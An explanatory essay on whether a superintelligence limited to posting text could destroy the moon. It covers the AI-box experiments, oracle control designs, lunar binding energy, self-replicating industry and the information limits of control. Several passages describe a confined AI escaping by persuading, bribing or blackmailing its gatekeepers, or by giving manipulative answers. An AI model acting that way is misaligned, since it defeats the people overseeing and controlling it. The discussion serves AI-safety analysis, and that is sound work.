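# Could an intelligent system that can only write text destroy the moon?

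## What does the thought experiment ask?

The thought experiment concerns an artificial agent of very high intelligence that can act in only one way, by posting text on the internet. It has no body, no robots and no weapons, and its goal is the destruction of the moon. The question is whether it could bring that about. Behind the odd choice of target lies a practical matter in AI safety: some researchers have proposed to keep a powerful AI system harmless by letting it do nothing except produce text, and the worth of that restriction depends on how far text alone can reach. The moon makes a good test because no message, weapon or machine in existence comes close to destroying it. (Rumours have started bank runs, so a goal of that kind would not test much.)

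A superintelligence is usually defined as a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The superintelligence in this thought experiment is text-only, meaning its only deliberate outputs are strings of characters. The thought experiment ignores the heat, light and radio noise that a running computer also gives off.

Someone who has a house built by letter is in a similar position on a small scale. Suppose she lives abroad, never visits the plot, and only writes to a builder. Her letters are her output channel, through which her choices affect the world. The builder's replies, his photographs and her bank statements are her observation channel, through which she learns what effect the letters have had. The builder, the bricklayers and the bank are intermediaries, meaning people, organisations or machines that act on the text. Each step between letter and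 house that somebody else must carry out is a layer of indirection. The builder reading the letter and hiring bricklayers is one layer, and the bricklayers laying the bricks is another. If a photograph shows the foundations in the wrong place, she has observed the mistake even if the photograph comes with the final bill. It counts as feedback only if it arrives before the walls go up, when she can still write back to have the mistake corrected.

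A few pages of letters are enough to get a house built because the intermediaries supply the rest. The builder already knows how to build a house, and courts and banks already enforce the bargain. If nobody has ever achieved the goal, either the text has to contain the missing skill or the intermediaries have to learn it along the way.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) similarly separates a "central system", which has the intelligence, from the "peripheral systems" it uses to change the world, and it counts words as peripheral. It illustrates the distinction with a patient who has locked-in syndrome and cannot affect anyone, however clever, because they can neither move nor speak. It also notes that a superintelligence starts with only the peripheral systems that already exist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a schematic version in which capability, autonomy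 and access together create the potential for consequential action. In that scheme, a text-only interface still counts as access if people rely on what it recommends.

Writing text may give a system a great deal of access to the world. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) lays out an argument that includes this step: restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent fail by default, because the world is full of people it can direct, organisations it can work through and tools it can use. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on AI risk, lists paying, blackmailing, tricking and simply asking people as ways to get help, and draws a comparison with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison shows that words alone can get people to act at a distance. But a boss in prison usually has an organisation that he built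 before his arrest, whose members know and fear him. An agent that starts without one would have to create it.

### Three readings of "could"

Two people can disagree about the moon while answering different questions, because "could" has at least three readings:

- Existence: some string of text, once posted, would lead to the moon's destruction.
- Search: a system could find such a string, or work it out reply by reply, from what it is able to know.
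- Success: the system would get its result in a world where people may notice what it is doing, object, and switch it off.

The claim that some text would lead to the moon's destruction is weak, because it requires only one text to work out of an enormous set, nearly all of which nobody would ever have a reason to write. The 95 printable characters of an ordinary keyboard allow $95^{1000}$, or about $10^{1978}$, different posts of a thousand characters. Longer texts include a correct design for every machine that words can describe and the most persuasive possible letter to every person alive. The claim is still false if nobody reads the post, or if physics or the deadline rules out the result.

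Whether an agent can find the right text depends on what it knows. A private password is a short string, but an agent cannot work it out by reasoning alone if the owner chose it at random and has leaked nothing. Chaos also limits what an agent can find, because tiny differences at the start of a chaotic system grow until they make forecasts useless. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that a superintelligence might find patterns humans have missed but could not recover the information that chaos has made unpredictable. There may be a post that would lead, through fifty years of coincidences, to the moon's destruction, but no agent could identify it in advance. Chaos matters most for long chains of events that run without correction, and much less for plans the agent can adjust as it goes. The woman with the house, for example, does not need to forecast the weather on the building site if the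 builder writes to her every week.

A related dispute concerns how far intelligence can work apart from its surroundings. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an exchange in which a critic objects to the picture of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can grow arbitrarily clever whatever its situation. The respondent says that no major technical voice in the field holds that view, but that some minds do function across a very wide range of environments, as humans did on the moon. So both sides accept that a mind needs material to work on, but they don't settle how much of it a text-only system would get.

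Success is harder again, and a yes to existence does not deliver it. Existence takes the world as fixed: given exactly these readers in exactly these moods, some text works. The agent does not know exactly which world it is in. It needs one plan (a rule for what to write next, given what it has seen so far) that works in most of the worlds it cannot tell apart, including those where a reader becomes suspicious. Write $w$ for such a world, $s$ for a string, $p$ for a plan and $\epsilon$ for a small chance of failure. The two claims are then

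$$\forall w\ \exists s:\ s \text{ works in } w \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists p:\ \Pr_w\left[\,p \text{ works in } w\,\right] \geq 1-\epsilon .$$

The left-hand claim can be true while the right-hand one is false. For example, some code opens a four-digit safe, but a thief may not be able to find it. If a faint click confirms each correct digit and wrong attempts have no consequences, the thief needs at most 40 tries. If the safe instead locks permanently at the third wrong digit, the thief can open it for only 15 of the 10,000 possible codes. A thief who hears no clicks and must enter whole codes, with the safe locking permanently at the third wrong one, can open it for only 3. Whether the thief finds the code depends on the feedback and on what happens after a mistake.

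The same gap appears in the best-known argument about text and persuasion. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) describes two people disagreeing about an AI confined to a single communications channel. One cannot imagine anything that even a superhuman mind could say to change his decision to keep it confined, which amounts to denying that such a message exists. The other answers that such a mind could "probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", which is a claim about whether the AI would succeed. They agree to settle it with a test in which one person plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper who has resolved to keep it in.

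Yudkowsky played the AI in five real tests of this kind, winning both of those held in 2002 and one of three later ones, according to RationalWiki's *AI-box experiment*. A single real win refutes that gatekeeper's claim that nothing could persuade him. It gives much less support to the claim about success, since each test involved one volunteer and no outside help. The players also kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

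### What a version of the question has to fix

Yudkowsky's rules, which he wrote after the second test, specify details that the moon question leaves open. Any answer depends on at least five of these details.

- Who reads the text. The box test has one gatekeeper, with both the power and the right to release the AI, and he may not consult friends. A public post may have millions of readers or none. A larger audience raises the chance that somebody acts on the text, and also the chance that somebody raises the alarm.
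- Whether the agent sees replies. The players in the box test chat back and forth. An agent that posts without ever reading has to put its whole plan into the text beforehand, with instructions for every way it might go wrong.
- How long it has. Two hours is the minimum in the test. A project on the scale of the moon would presumably need years at the least, and somebody has to keep the computer running for all of them.
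- Whether readers know what it is and what it wants. The gatekeeper knows that he is talking to an AI that seeks release. Readers of an anonymous post may take its writer for a human with an ordinary interest in rockets.
- Whether it may write program code. Code is text too, but a computer executes it without needing to be convinced. If code counts, some of the intermediaries never get suspicious.

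Under the rules of the box test, the AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. It does not win if he merely accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device or allows it a connection that can send requests to web servers, although Yudkowsky remarks that a real AI could obviously use such things to escape. The moon question needs the opposite rule. An accepted blueprint should count, because it could help the AI destroy the moon without anyone agreeing to release it.

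The test is also easier for the AI than the real world would be. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can type that it has provided one, and both players assume that it works. The AI player also supplies the results of any test the gatekeeper runs. A real text-only system would have to produce a working cure, and a working design for whatever is to destroy the moon.

### Triggered and built goals

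When a head of government orders an attack, a few sentences can lead to the destruction of cities. The order supplies almost none of the energy. It sets in motion an army that already has fuel, shells and officers trained to obey. War in such a country is a triggered goal, meaning that the energy or machinery it needs already exists and only has to be released.

A built goal is one for which the needed energy or machinery must first be made. A bishop can order a cathedral, for example, but masons then have to cut the stone, carters have to move it, and someone has to find the money for their wages for decades. A system that can only write text can direct such work from start to finish, but it has to keep directing it through many layers of indirection, while designs fail and money runs short.

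For a triggered goal, the agent may only need to reach one person at the right moment, and opponents may have only minutes to react. A built goal takes years, so opponents have time to notice, and the agent has time to learn from failures if it has an observation channel. Destroying the moon is a built goal, because nothing that exists stores or delivers anything close to the energy required. Machinery that copies itself from raw materials would blur the distinction somewhat, because someone would have to build the first machine, but it could then multiply without further builders.

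Arguments for the power of text often rest on cases where text triggers capabilities that already exist. *Memetic Judo #2*, a collection of ways in which an AI without a body might affect the world, credits Karl von Wendt with a short argument: if such an AI could not change the world much, neither could a human dictator, who cannot invade other countries on his own. The comparison shows that an agent does not need to act physically to have large effects. It gives less support to the claim that an agent could destroy the moon, because the dictator commands an existing army and people used to obeying him, whereas the agent would need people who owe it nothing to build machines that do not yet exist.

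### From the confined AI to the moon

The box test belongs to a longer debate about oracles, which are AI systems designed only to answer questions. The discussion forum LessWrong credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name in its encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI*. In *Re: Passive AI*, a 2005 message to the SL4 mailing list, Bostrom argued that a wise user could ask such a system questions that would make later steps safer, but conceded that an unwise user might ask dangerous ones. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed methods for controlling an oracle and found considerable challenges even with such a narrow design. *Extinction Risks from AI* is much less hopeful about restrictions, but worry about them dates from early in the debate.

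*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even an AI in a perfect box "can affect the world through its answers". It might bribe or blackmail its controllers, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers whose subtle effects lead to its release. The paper proposes two designs in response. The counterfactual oracle is certain to shut down before anyone reads its answer, so it has no incentive to write something manipulative. The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that its operators know or strongly suspect to be safe. Both designs produce only text, but they are very different from an agent posting freely on the internet, so knowing that a system is text-only is not enough to tell how dangerous it is.

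That older debate was about whether the system could get itself released, and the participants mostly assumed that a superintelligence at large would get what it wanted. The moon version begins where the box test ends, with a system that already addresses the public, and the open question is what it could do from there. Yudkowsky's own writing moved the same way. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* he tells readers to picture an entire alien civilization rather than a bookish thinker inside the internet sending malicious emails. He later presented the wider question as a quiz show in which two contestants guess what a superintelligence could and could not do.

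The moon version has no known author. The most similar scenario is probably in *How To Eat the Moon*, a question on a website for scientific speculation. It describes a superintelligence with a permanent presence across the internet that prefers to leave the Earth alone and turn the moon's $7.34\times10^{22}$ kilograms into computing hardware in roughly the same orbit. This superintelligence is not limited to writing text. The person asking takes its abilities as given and asks how it would get to the moon in secret, what it should do there, and how long the work would take.

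## What would destroying the moon take?

Destroying the moon here means moving its pieces far enough apart that they never fall back together. If the moon were smashed but the pieces moved apart too slowly, gravity would pull most of them back together into a hotter moon with a new surface. The minimum energy needed to destroy the moon is its gravitational binding energy.

### The energy that holds the moon together

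To work out the binding energy, imagine peeling the moon in thin layers, like an onion, and carrying each layer off to a great distance. When a ball of radius $r$ is left, its mass is $\frac{4}{3}\pi\rho r^3$, where $\rho$ is the density of the rock. The outermost layer of that ball, of thickness $dr$, has a mass of $4\pi r^2\rho\,dr$. The energy needed to carry it away is the product of the two masses, times the gravitational constant $G$ (which sets the strength of gravity between any two masses), divided by $r$. Adding up all the layers out to the moon's full radius $R$ gives

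$$U=\int_0^R \frac{G}{r}\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\pi\rho r^3\right)\left(4\pi r^2\rho\right)dr=\frac{16}{15}\pi^2G\rho^2R^5=\frac{3GM^2}{5R},$$

where $M$ is the moon's whole mass. The list of constants in UNLV's *Moon map Moon image, near side with labels* has $M = 7.342\times10^{22}$ kilograms, $R = 1{,}737.1$ kilometres and $G = 6.674\times10^{-11}$ in metric units, so $U$ comes to about $1.24\times10^{29}$ joules. The formula assumes the same density all the way through. The real moon is slightly denser towards the centre, but the correction is small.

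Destroying the moon would be difficult because the moon is so massive. Its binding energy averages only 1.7 megajoules per kilogram. Melting a kilogram of cold rock takes about 1.6 megajoules, and a kilogram of TNT releases 4.2.

| Source of energy | Size | Amount that equals the binding energy |
|---|---|---|
| The world's nuclear arsenals | of order $10^{19}$ J | about 12 billion times over |
| World energy use | about $6\times10^{20}$ J a year | about 200 million years |
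| Sunlight falling on the moon | $1.3\times10^{16}$ W | about 300,000 years |
| The Sun's whole output | $3.8\times10^{26}$ W | about five and a half minutes |

The Sun gives out enough energy in under six minutes, but only one part in 30 billion of its light falls on the moon.

### Shortcuts

An asteroid that hits the moon at 20 kilometres per second delivers 200 megajoules per kilogram, so it would need a mass of about $6\times10^{20}$ kilograms to supply the moon's whole binding energy. That is two thirds of the mass of Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. This assumes that all the energy goes into throwing rock apart, but in a real collision much of it heats and melts the rock. If only a tenth went into throwing rock apart, the impactor would need about two and a half times the mass of the entire asteroid belt. The impact that dug the South Pole–Aitken basin, the moon's largest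 impact structure, had an energy of roughly $4\times10^{26}$ joules, about a three-hundredth of the binding energy.

Somebody would also have to steer the impactor. Moving Ceres onto an orbit that reaches Earth's would take a change in speed of about 5 kilometres per second, and by the route that needs the least energy it would arrive at only about 7 kilometres per second. Bodies much further out are easier to use, because the Sun's gravity would supply most of the impact energy. At Pluto's distance, a body orbits at under 5 kilometres per second. Stopping it and sending it slowly backwards would take a change of just under 6 kilometres per second. It would then fall for 46 years and hit the moon head-on at about 70 kilometres per second. At that speed, a body of $5\times10^{19}$ kilograms would be enough, and turning it round would take about $8\times10^{26}$ joules, 150 times less than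 the collision would release. This is probably the best of the simple shortcuts, but it would still take more than a million years of world energy use, and it again assumes that none of the collision's energy is wasted.

Earth's gravity could also do the breaking. Within about 18,000 kilometres of Earth's centre (the Roche limit), Earth would pull so much harder on the moon's near side than on its far side that the moon would come apart. The moon now orbits at 384,400 kilometres, moving at 1.02 kilometres per second. To dip to 18,000 kilometres it would have to slow to about 0.31, so the change of momentum is

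$$7.3\times10^{22}\ \text{kg}\times 720\ \text{m/s}\approx 5\times10^{25}\ \text{kg m/s}.$$

Asteroids arriving at 20 kilometres per second would need a combined mass of $2.6\times10^{21}$ kilograms to supply that much momentum, about four times the mass of the impactor that would carry the binding energy. Engines on the moon could instead brake it by throwing its own rock forwards. An intermediate speed works best, because slower rock gives less push per kilogram and faster rock takes more energy for the same push. Even at that speed, braking the moon takes about $10^{29}$ joules, nearly as much energy as taking it apart, and uses up a quarter of its mass.

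Nature holds enough energy to destroy the moon. The moon would release more than ten times its own binding energy if it fell to 18,000 kilometres from Earth's centre. Fusing all the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, would release about a hundred times the moon's binding energy. But someone would first have to build machinery that can slow the moon, turn a small icy world around, or extract and fuse an ocean's worth of deuterium. No existing machinery comes close, so a message could not simply trigger the release of this energy. The time needed to destroy the moon therefore depends on how fast the machinery can grow.

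### An industry that doubles

Self-replicating industry means machines that make more of themselves from raw materials and so grow exponentially. Suppose that the first plant has a power of one megawatt, written $P_0$, and that the industry's power doubles every $T$ years. If all of that power goes towards the goal, the energy delivered after a time $t$ is

$$E(t)=\frac{P_0\,T}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/T}-1\right).$$

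With a doubling time of one year, $E$ reaches the moon's binding energy after about 51 doublings, or 51 years. With a doubling time of five years it takes about 49 doublings, or 245 years. (Each doubling lasts longer and so delivers more energy, which is why slightly fewer are needed.)

The result depends much more on the doubling time than on most of the other assumptions, which change it very little. Starting with a plant a thousand times larger saves only ten doublings, and wasting nine tenths of the energy adds only three or four.

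Sunlight is the first limit on the industry's growth. At the end of the 51 years, the industry uses $2.7\times10^{21}$ watts, over 200,000 times the sunlight that falls on the moon. An industry with all its solar collectors on the lunar surface would run short of power after about 34 doublings, and would then need some 300,000 years to finish. The collectors therefore have to be somewhere else, most plausibly in orbit around the Sun. At Earth's distance from the Sun, collectors that turned a third of the light into useful power would have to cover over 600,000 times the area of the moon's disc. Slower growth lowers the final power, but even with a doubling time of five years it is still about 42,000 times the sunlight that falls on the moon.

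### Designs for a self-replicating industry

Engineers have worked on designs of this kind for more than forty years. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, has a chapter proposing a lunar factory that builds copies of itself. The chapter also reviews common objections to self-copying machines. One is that the machine needs a description of itself, which has to include a description of the description, and so on without end. The mathematician John von Neumann had already found a way around this. His imagined machine follows the instructions on a tape to build a duplicate body, then copies the tape into it, so the tape never has to describe itself.

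The NASA factory would start as a "seed" of 100 tonnes. Robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs and dig up more soil in a ring around the site. Chemical plants would extract the useful elements, and workshops would make those into parts, which robots would assemble, all under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting work from the same study, estimated that a seed able to make 100 tonnes of its own components a year would need about 1.7 megawatts, within a range of 0.47 to 11.5. The one-megawatt plant that doubles yearly is therefore close to an actual design. But the team chose one year as a trial value for the doubling time, and Freitas and Zachary describe the numbers for the components as "only crude estimates".

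Freitas and Zachary calculate that such a factory could produce a million tonnes a year after ten years of growth, and 4 billion after eighteen, roughly the industrial output of all humanity when they wrote. These figures depend on every machine being able to help build the next copy. If each unit works only on its own replica, the same setup gives about 13 million tonnes a year after eighteen years, some 300 times less. Geometry may also slow growth. Freitas and Zachary cite an argument that identical units packed together on a plane soon run out of free sides, after which growth is only quadratic. They reply that a factory can keep channels open to its inner parts, or rearrange those parts.

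The harder problem is closure, the factory's ability to supply all the materials, energy and information that go into a copy of itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls nearly 100% closure the most critical issue, because the factory must also make the tools that make its components. Earlier studies that Freitas and Zachary review found 90 to 96% closure of materials attainable, with Earth supplying the rest as "vitamin parts" such as microchips and ball bearings. Earth could do this for a small seed factory but not for a growing industry. At Freitas and Zachary's ratio of mass to power, an industry that used all the sunlight on the moon would weigh about 760 billion tonnes, and Earth would have to launch 4% of that, or 30 billion tonnes of parts. Whether machines can make the remaining parts themselves is still in dispute. Marinko (2026) examines the idea from the standpoint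 of metal production in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*.

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) start with a much smaller set of machines that cannot copy itself. People on Earth operate the first 7.7 tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and robots. These machines build a second generation that is cruder and 2.5 times as heavy, because the early alloys are poor. Later generations improve until the sixth can make everything it needs, including chips. In their model, this takes about 20 years and requires landing between 12 and 41 tonnes on the moon. They estimate that getting the cargo for the 12-tonne case as far as low Earth orbit would cost about half a billion dollars, compared with 4 billion for a 100-tonne seed.

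After that, they assume the industry's energy use triples every year. It overtakes US energy use within 11 years of the fifth generation, passes a million times that figure 12 years later, and a billion times after another decade. A billion times US energy use is about $10^{29}$ joules a year, which is almost the moon's binding energy.

Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough. It leaves out the cost of developing the machines and of paying people to operate them, and the growth rate is sensitive to its assumptions. With the 3D printers then on sale, a generation could take as long as ten years instead of two, though the team expects casting parts in moulds to be faster. Cutting usable sunlight from 70% to 40% of the lunar month reduces the growth more than tenfold. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) considers a lunar outpost highly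 desirable during the early stages, and estimates that the outpost and hardware development together would take less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Mercury's binding energy is $1.8\times10^{30}$ joules, more than fourteen times the moon's. The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. It assumes that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of that power lifts rock into space, half of the rock becomes new collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury to lift more rock. On these assumptions, taking the planet apart takes 31 years, and most of its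 mass is removed in the last four.

The speed comes from treating energy as the only limit. In five years, one square kilometre of collectors gathers enough energy to lift the rock for nearly 700 more, which amounts to doubling about every six months. The mines and factories would have to multiply just as fast, but the calculation does not model them. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with physics than to estimate when anyone could build it. They expect self-replicating machines within "the next few millennia", so their 31 years is how long the job would take once the technology exists.

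### What the doubling calculation leaves out

At Freitas and Zachary's ratio of mass to power, the finished industry in the one-year example would weigh $1.6\times10^{20}$ kilograms, about 0.2% of the moon, so the moon has more than enough total mass to build it. A shortage of particular elements could still limit its growth. Freitas and Zachary define an extraction ratio for each element as the kilograms of lunar soil that a factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of machine. If the scarcest element had a ratio above about 460, the whole moon would not contain enough of it to build the industry.

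Waste heat is much more serious. If a tenth of the power turned into heat at the moon's surface at the end of the 51 years, the surface would have to reach about 3,400 kelvin to radiate that heat away, which is hot enough to boil rock. Even 1% would keep the surface at about 1,900 kelvin, several hundred degrees above rock's melting point. With a tenth of the power going to waste, the industry would have to spread the work over roughly 200 years to hold the surface at 1,000 kelvin. Faster doubling would not help unless the machines could cut the waste or keep the heat away from the moon.

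The Mercury plan has the same problem. Nine tenths of its power does not go into lifting rock. If that power became heat on the planet, the surface would be hotter than 10,000 kelvin in the final years. Armstrong and Sandberg list cooling the core as a concern, and some of the processing could take place in orbit. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman likes their paper but finds this style of engineering easy to criticise.

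An industry that delivers the energy over decades has to throw each load of rock off the moon at more than escape speed, which is 2.4 kilometres per second at the present surface. If it only heated the moon, the rock would radiate the energy away. Rock that only just escapes the moon still orbits Earth close to the moon's old path, where it could slowly gather into a new moon. Sending all of it out of Earth orbit would take about 30% more energy. The industry could also use the rock as building material, as in the Mercury plan.

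### Lunar industry in 2026

All these timetables start when the first plant can copy itself, and no such plant exists in 2026. Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon* describes a field guide from LunA-10, a study by the US defence research agency DARPA. The guide places 2025 to 2030 in an "Exploration Age" of one-off, government-backed missions, with little infrastructure beyond the individual landers. The later goal is for NASA and companies to be able to buy power and data on the moon as services. Those services would be useful to a factory, but building one would still take much more work.

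Even the first step, obtaining raw materials, has gone slowly. In March 2025 the commercial lander Athena, which carried a NASA drill to look for ice, came to rest on its side and lost power within about a day. On Mars, NASA's MOXIE experiment made 122 grams of oxygen from the atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. The field tests of oxygen plants and excavators that Metzger and colleagues cited took place on a volcano in Hawaii. The most uncertain part of any estimate is how long it would take to get from such tests to a plant on the moon that makes its own chips and motors, and doubling times don't help to estimate it. The calculation also leaves out whether people would allow such an industry.

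### Lesser damage

Damaging the moon would take far less energy than destroying it. The crater energies below are rough estimates from standard impact formulas, and the last two columns apply the same growth calculation, starting from one megawatt.

| Damage | Energy | Time if power doubles yearly | Time if it doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2 km crater, visible in a good amateur telescope | about $5\times10^{16}$ J | 10 years | 39 years |
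| An 8 km crater | about $10^{19}$ J | 18 years | 77 years |
| A 90 km crater, at the limit of the naked eye | about $10^{23}$ J | 31 years | 144 years |
| The top metre of the whole surface melted | about $2\times10^{23}$ J | 32 years | 149 years |
| A second South Pole–Aitken basin | about $4\times10^{26}$ J | 43 years | 203 years |
| The whole moon dispersed | $1.24\times10^{29}$ J | 51 years | 245 years |

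The smallest of these craters would take an explosion of about twelve megatons of TNT, which is less than the largest Cold War bombs released. In the late 1950s the US Air Force studied setting off a nuclear bomb on the moon as a display for people on Earth. A crater visible through a telescope is therefore close to a triggered goal, since rockets and warheads exist and somebody would mainly have to decide to use them. Setting off all the world's warheads together in one place would dig a crater about 8 kilometres across, so anything larger would require new machinery.

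## How much depends on the output channels?

A one-word order could set off a twelve-megaton bomb, so the length of a message doesn't limit the energy of its effects. A narrow output channel limits how precisely the system can choose among possible results.

### What a message can specify

A bit is the information in one choice between two options, so a message of $n$ bits picks one of $2^n$ possibilities. A yes-or-no answer has one bit. Suppose the operators of a dam ask an AI system whether to release 100 million cubic metres of water held 100 metres above the valley. A yes would release about $10^{14}$ joules, as much as 23 kilotons of TNT. But the system would only be choosing between two outcomes that other people had set up by building the dam and asking the question. It could not use a one-bit answer to request something else, such as a rocket.

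For longer texts, the number of bits depends on how predictable the writing is, because a letter that the reader could have predicted carries little information. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured the predictability of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by having people guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time. In a typical trial, the guesser got 79 of 102 characters right at the first attempt. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter when the reader knows the preceding hundred or so letters.

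| Message | Information | Possibilities it picks from |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 1 bit | 2 |
| A post of 280 characters | about 280 bits | about $2\times10^{84}$ |
| A book of 600,000 characters | about 600,000 bits | about $10^{180,000}$ |

A single post can therefore pick one item from a list longer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about $10^{80}$. This estimate is rough, because Shannon's experiments only placed the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, according to *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996), and a 1978 study lowered the upper bound to 1.25. Shannon's range gives 168 to 364 bits for a 280-character post. That range is for typical prose, which a text-only system need not write. A post of the same length that used all 95 keyboard characters equally often would carry about 1,840 bits,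 although it would look like gibberish to a human reader.

An agent that published one ordinary post every second would produce about a gigabyte in a year. Somebody reading 250 words a minute takes in roughly 25 bits a second, and would need more than eleven years without sleep to read it all. If an agent can post freely, readers' attention will usually limit it before the channel's capacity does.

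Shannon also showed how much of a message the reader supplies. In another trial, the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right, and Shannon wrote down only the 40 that the guesser missed. A second person who guessed in exactly the same way could rebuild the whole passage from those 40 letters. Similarly, an engineer who has built rocket engines needs only the parts of a new engine's design that she couldn't have worked out herself, while a reader with no training also needs a textbook.

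### Control without information

To push the world towards a chosen result, an agent usually has to know what state the world is in. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much this knowledge is worth in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They measure uncertainty by entropy,

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the system is in state $x$. Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which state the system is in. A controller reduces entropy when it takes a system that might be in any of many states and brings it into one of a few.

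Touchette and Lloyd compare open-loop control, which acts without looking, with closed-loop control, which looks first and then acts. A hand brake is open-loop, because it does the same thing whatever the car is doing. Their main result is

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}\leq\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}+I(X;C).$$

The left-hand side is the reduction in entropy that a controller can achieve by observing the system. The first term on the right is the largest reduction it could achieve without observing, and $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits it has learned about the system's state, so each bit learned increases the achievable reduction by at most one bit.

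Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gives a simple proof. Once a controller has taken a reading, it can't distinguish between the states that are still possible, so it acts on them blindly. The reading lowers the average uncertainty by $I(X;C)$ bits, and the blind action can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ more.

Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a controller can only turn it over or leave it. If the controller can't see the coin, the odds stay even whatever it does. If it can see the coin, it can always produce heads, so one bit of observation removes one bit of uncertainty. If its observation is wrong 11% of the time, it gets only half a bit of information, and the coin still ends up showing tails 11% of the time.

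The bound also quantifies the difficulty of controlling a chaotic system. In a simple chaotic system where small errors double at every step, an uncertainty of one part in a thousand fills the whole range after ten steps. If none of the available actions makes the system less chaotic, a controller must receive at least one new bit of information about the system per step to keep its uncertainty from growing, however much text it sends.

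Greater intelligence would not remove limits of this kind. Older results in control theory often assumed a restricted type of controller, so a cleverer design might have avoided them. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) explains that later limits, based on information, hold for any stabilising controller that acts only on what has already happened, including controllers that learn.

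Under Touchette and Lloyd's bound, a system that knows nothing about an uncertain world can't steer it precisely, unless its available actions would work whatever the state of the world. The bound doesn't limit how much energy an action releases or how many people take part. It matters more for the machinery than for the moon's final state, since any lasting scattering of the rubble will do. A factory that makes its own microchips needs great precision, and somebody or something has to measure whether each part has come out right.

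### Ashby's law

Touchette and Lloyd's bound concerns what a controller knows, while an older law concerns how many different things it can do. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby describes a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, who represents disturbances from the world, picks a row. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The regulator wants to get the same outcome every time.

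Suppose that the table has nine rows and three columns, and that no column contains the same outcome twice. Any given outcome then appears at most three times in the whole table, so at most three rows can lead to it. The regulator can't get the number of different outcomes below three. In general, with $V_D$ for the variety of disturbances, $V_R$ for the variety of responses and $V_O$ for the variety of outcomes, all measured in bits,

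$$V_O\geq V_D-V_R .$$

By Ashby's law of requisite variety, if a factory can break down in 1,000 ways that each need a different remedy, a supervisor with only ten possible instructions can't reduce the number of different outcomes below 100. A supervisor who can only answer yes or no can't reduce it below 500.

The condition about columns matters because one response often deals with several disturbances. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. One drinks only sherry or wine, another only gin or brandy, and the third only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Two bottles are enough, since gin suits the second guest and sherry suits the other two.

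Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for buffering, meaning variety that disappears without any response from the controller. It rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

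For a text-only system, the buffering comes largely from its intermediaries. The woman who had her house built by letter did not have to write about every bent nail, because the builder dealt with those himself. If the engineers at the factory can fix 990 of the 1,000 faults on their own, the system only has to send instructions for the other ten. Ashby's law therefore rules out running a complicated project through a narrow channel when the people at the other end are passive, but not when they are skilled and want it to succeed.

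### How much one observed bit can unlock

The AI researcher John Wentworth asked how much extra influence an agent can gain by observing one more bit. He imagines giving the agent a random goal, letting it act, and then showing only the outcome to an onlooker. He measures the agent's optimisation by the number of bits the onlooker learns about the goal. He first conjectured that one more bit of observation allows at most one more bit of optimisation, which fits the example of the coin under the cup exactly.

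The conjecture turned out to be false. Suppose a channel can carry a million bits of the agent's choice but works only for someone who enters a random 50-bit password. An agent that has to guess the password succeeds with probability $2^{-50}$, so it can expect to perform about a billionth of a bit of optimisation. An agent that has seen the password can perform a million bits. Each bit of the password that the agent sees roughly doubles the optimisation it can expect to perform. Under the conjecture, each bit seen could have added at most one bit of optimisation.

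If the right password lets the agent overwrite a million random bits, then 50 bits of observation can remove a million bits of uncertainty. This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's bound because the bound's open-loop term is a maximum over every possible starting point, as the 2004 paper specifies. One possible starting point is that the agent already has the password, and from there it could overwrite the million bits without observing anything. So where locks exist, the bound allows a small observation to have very large effects.

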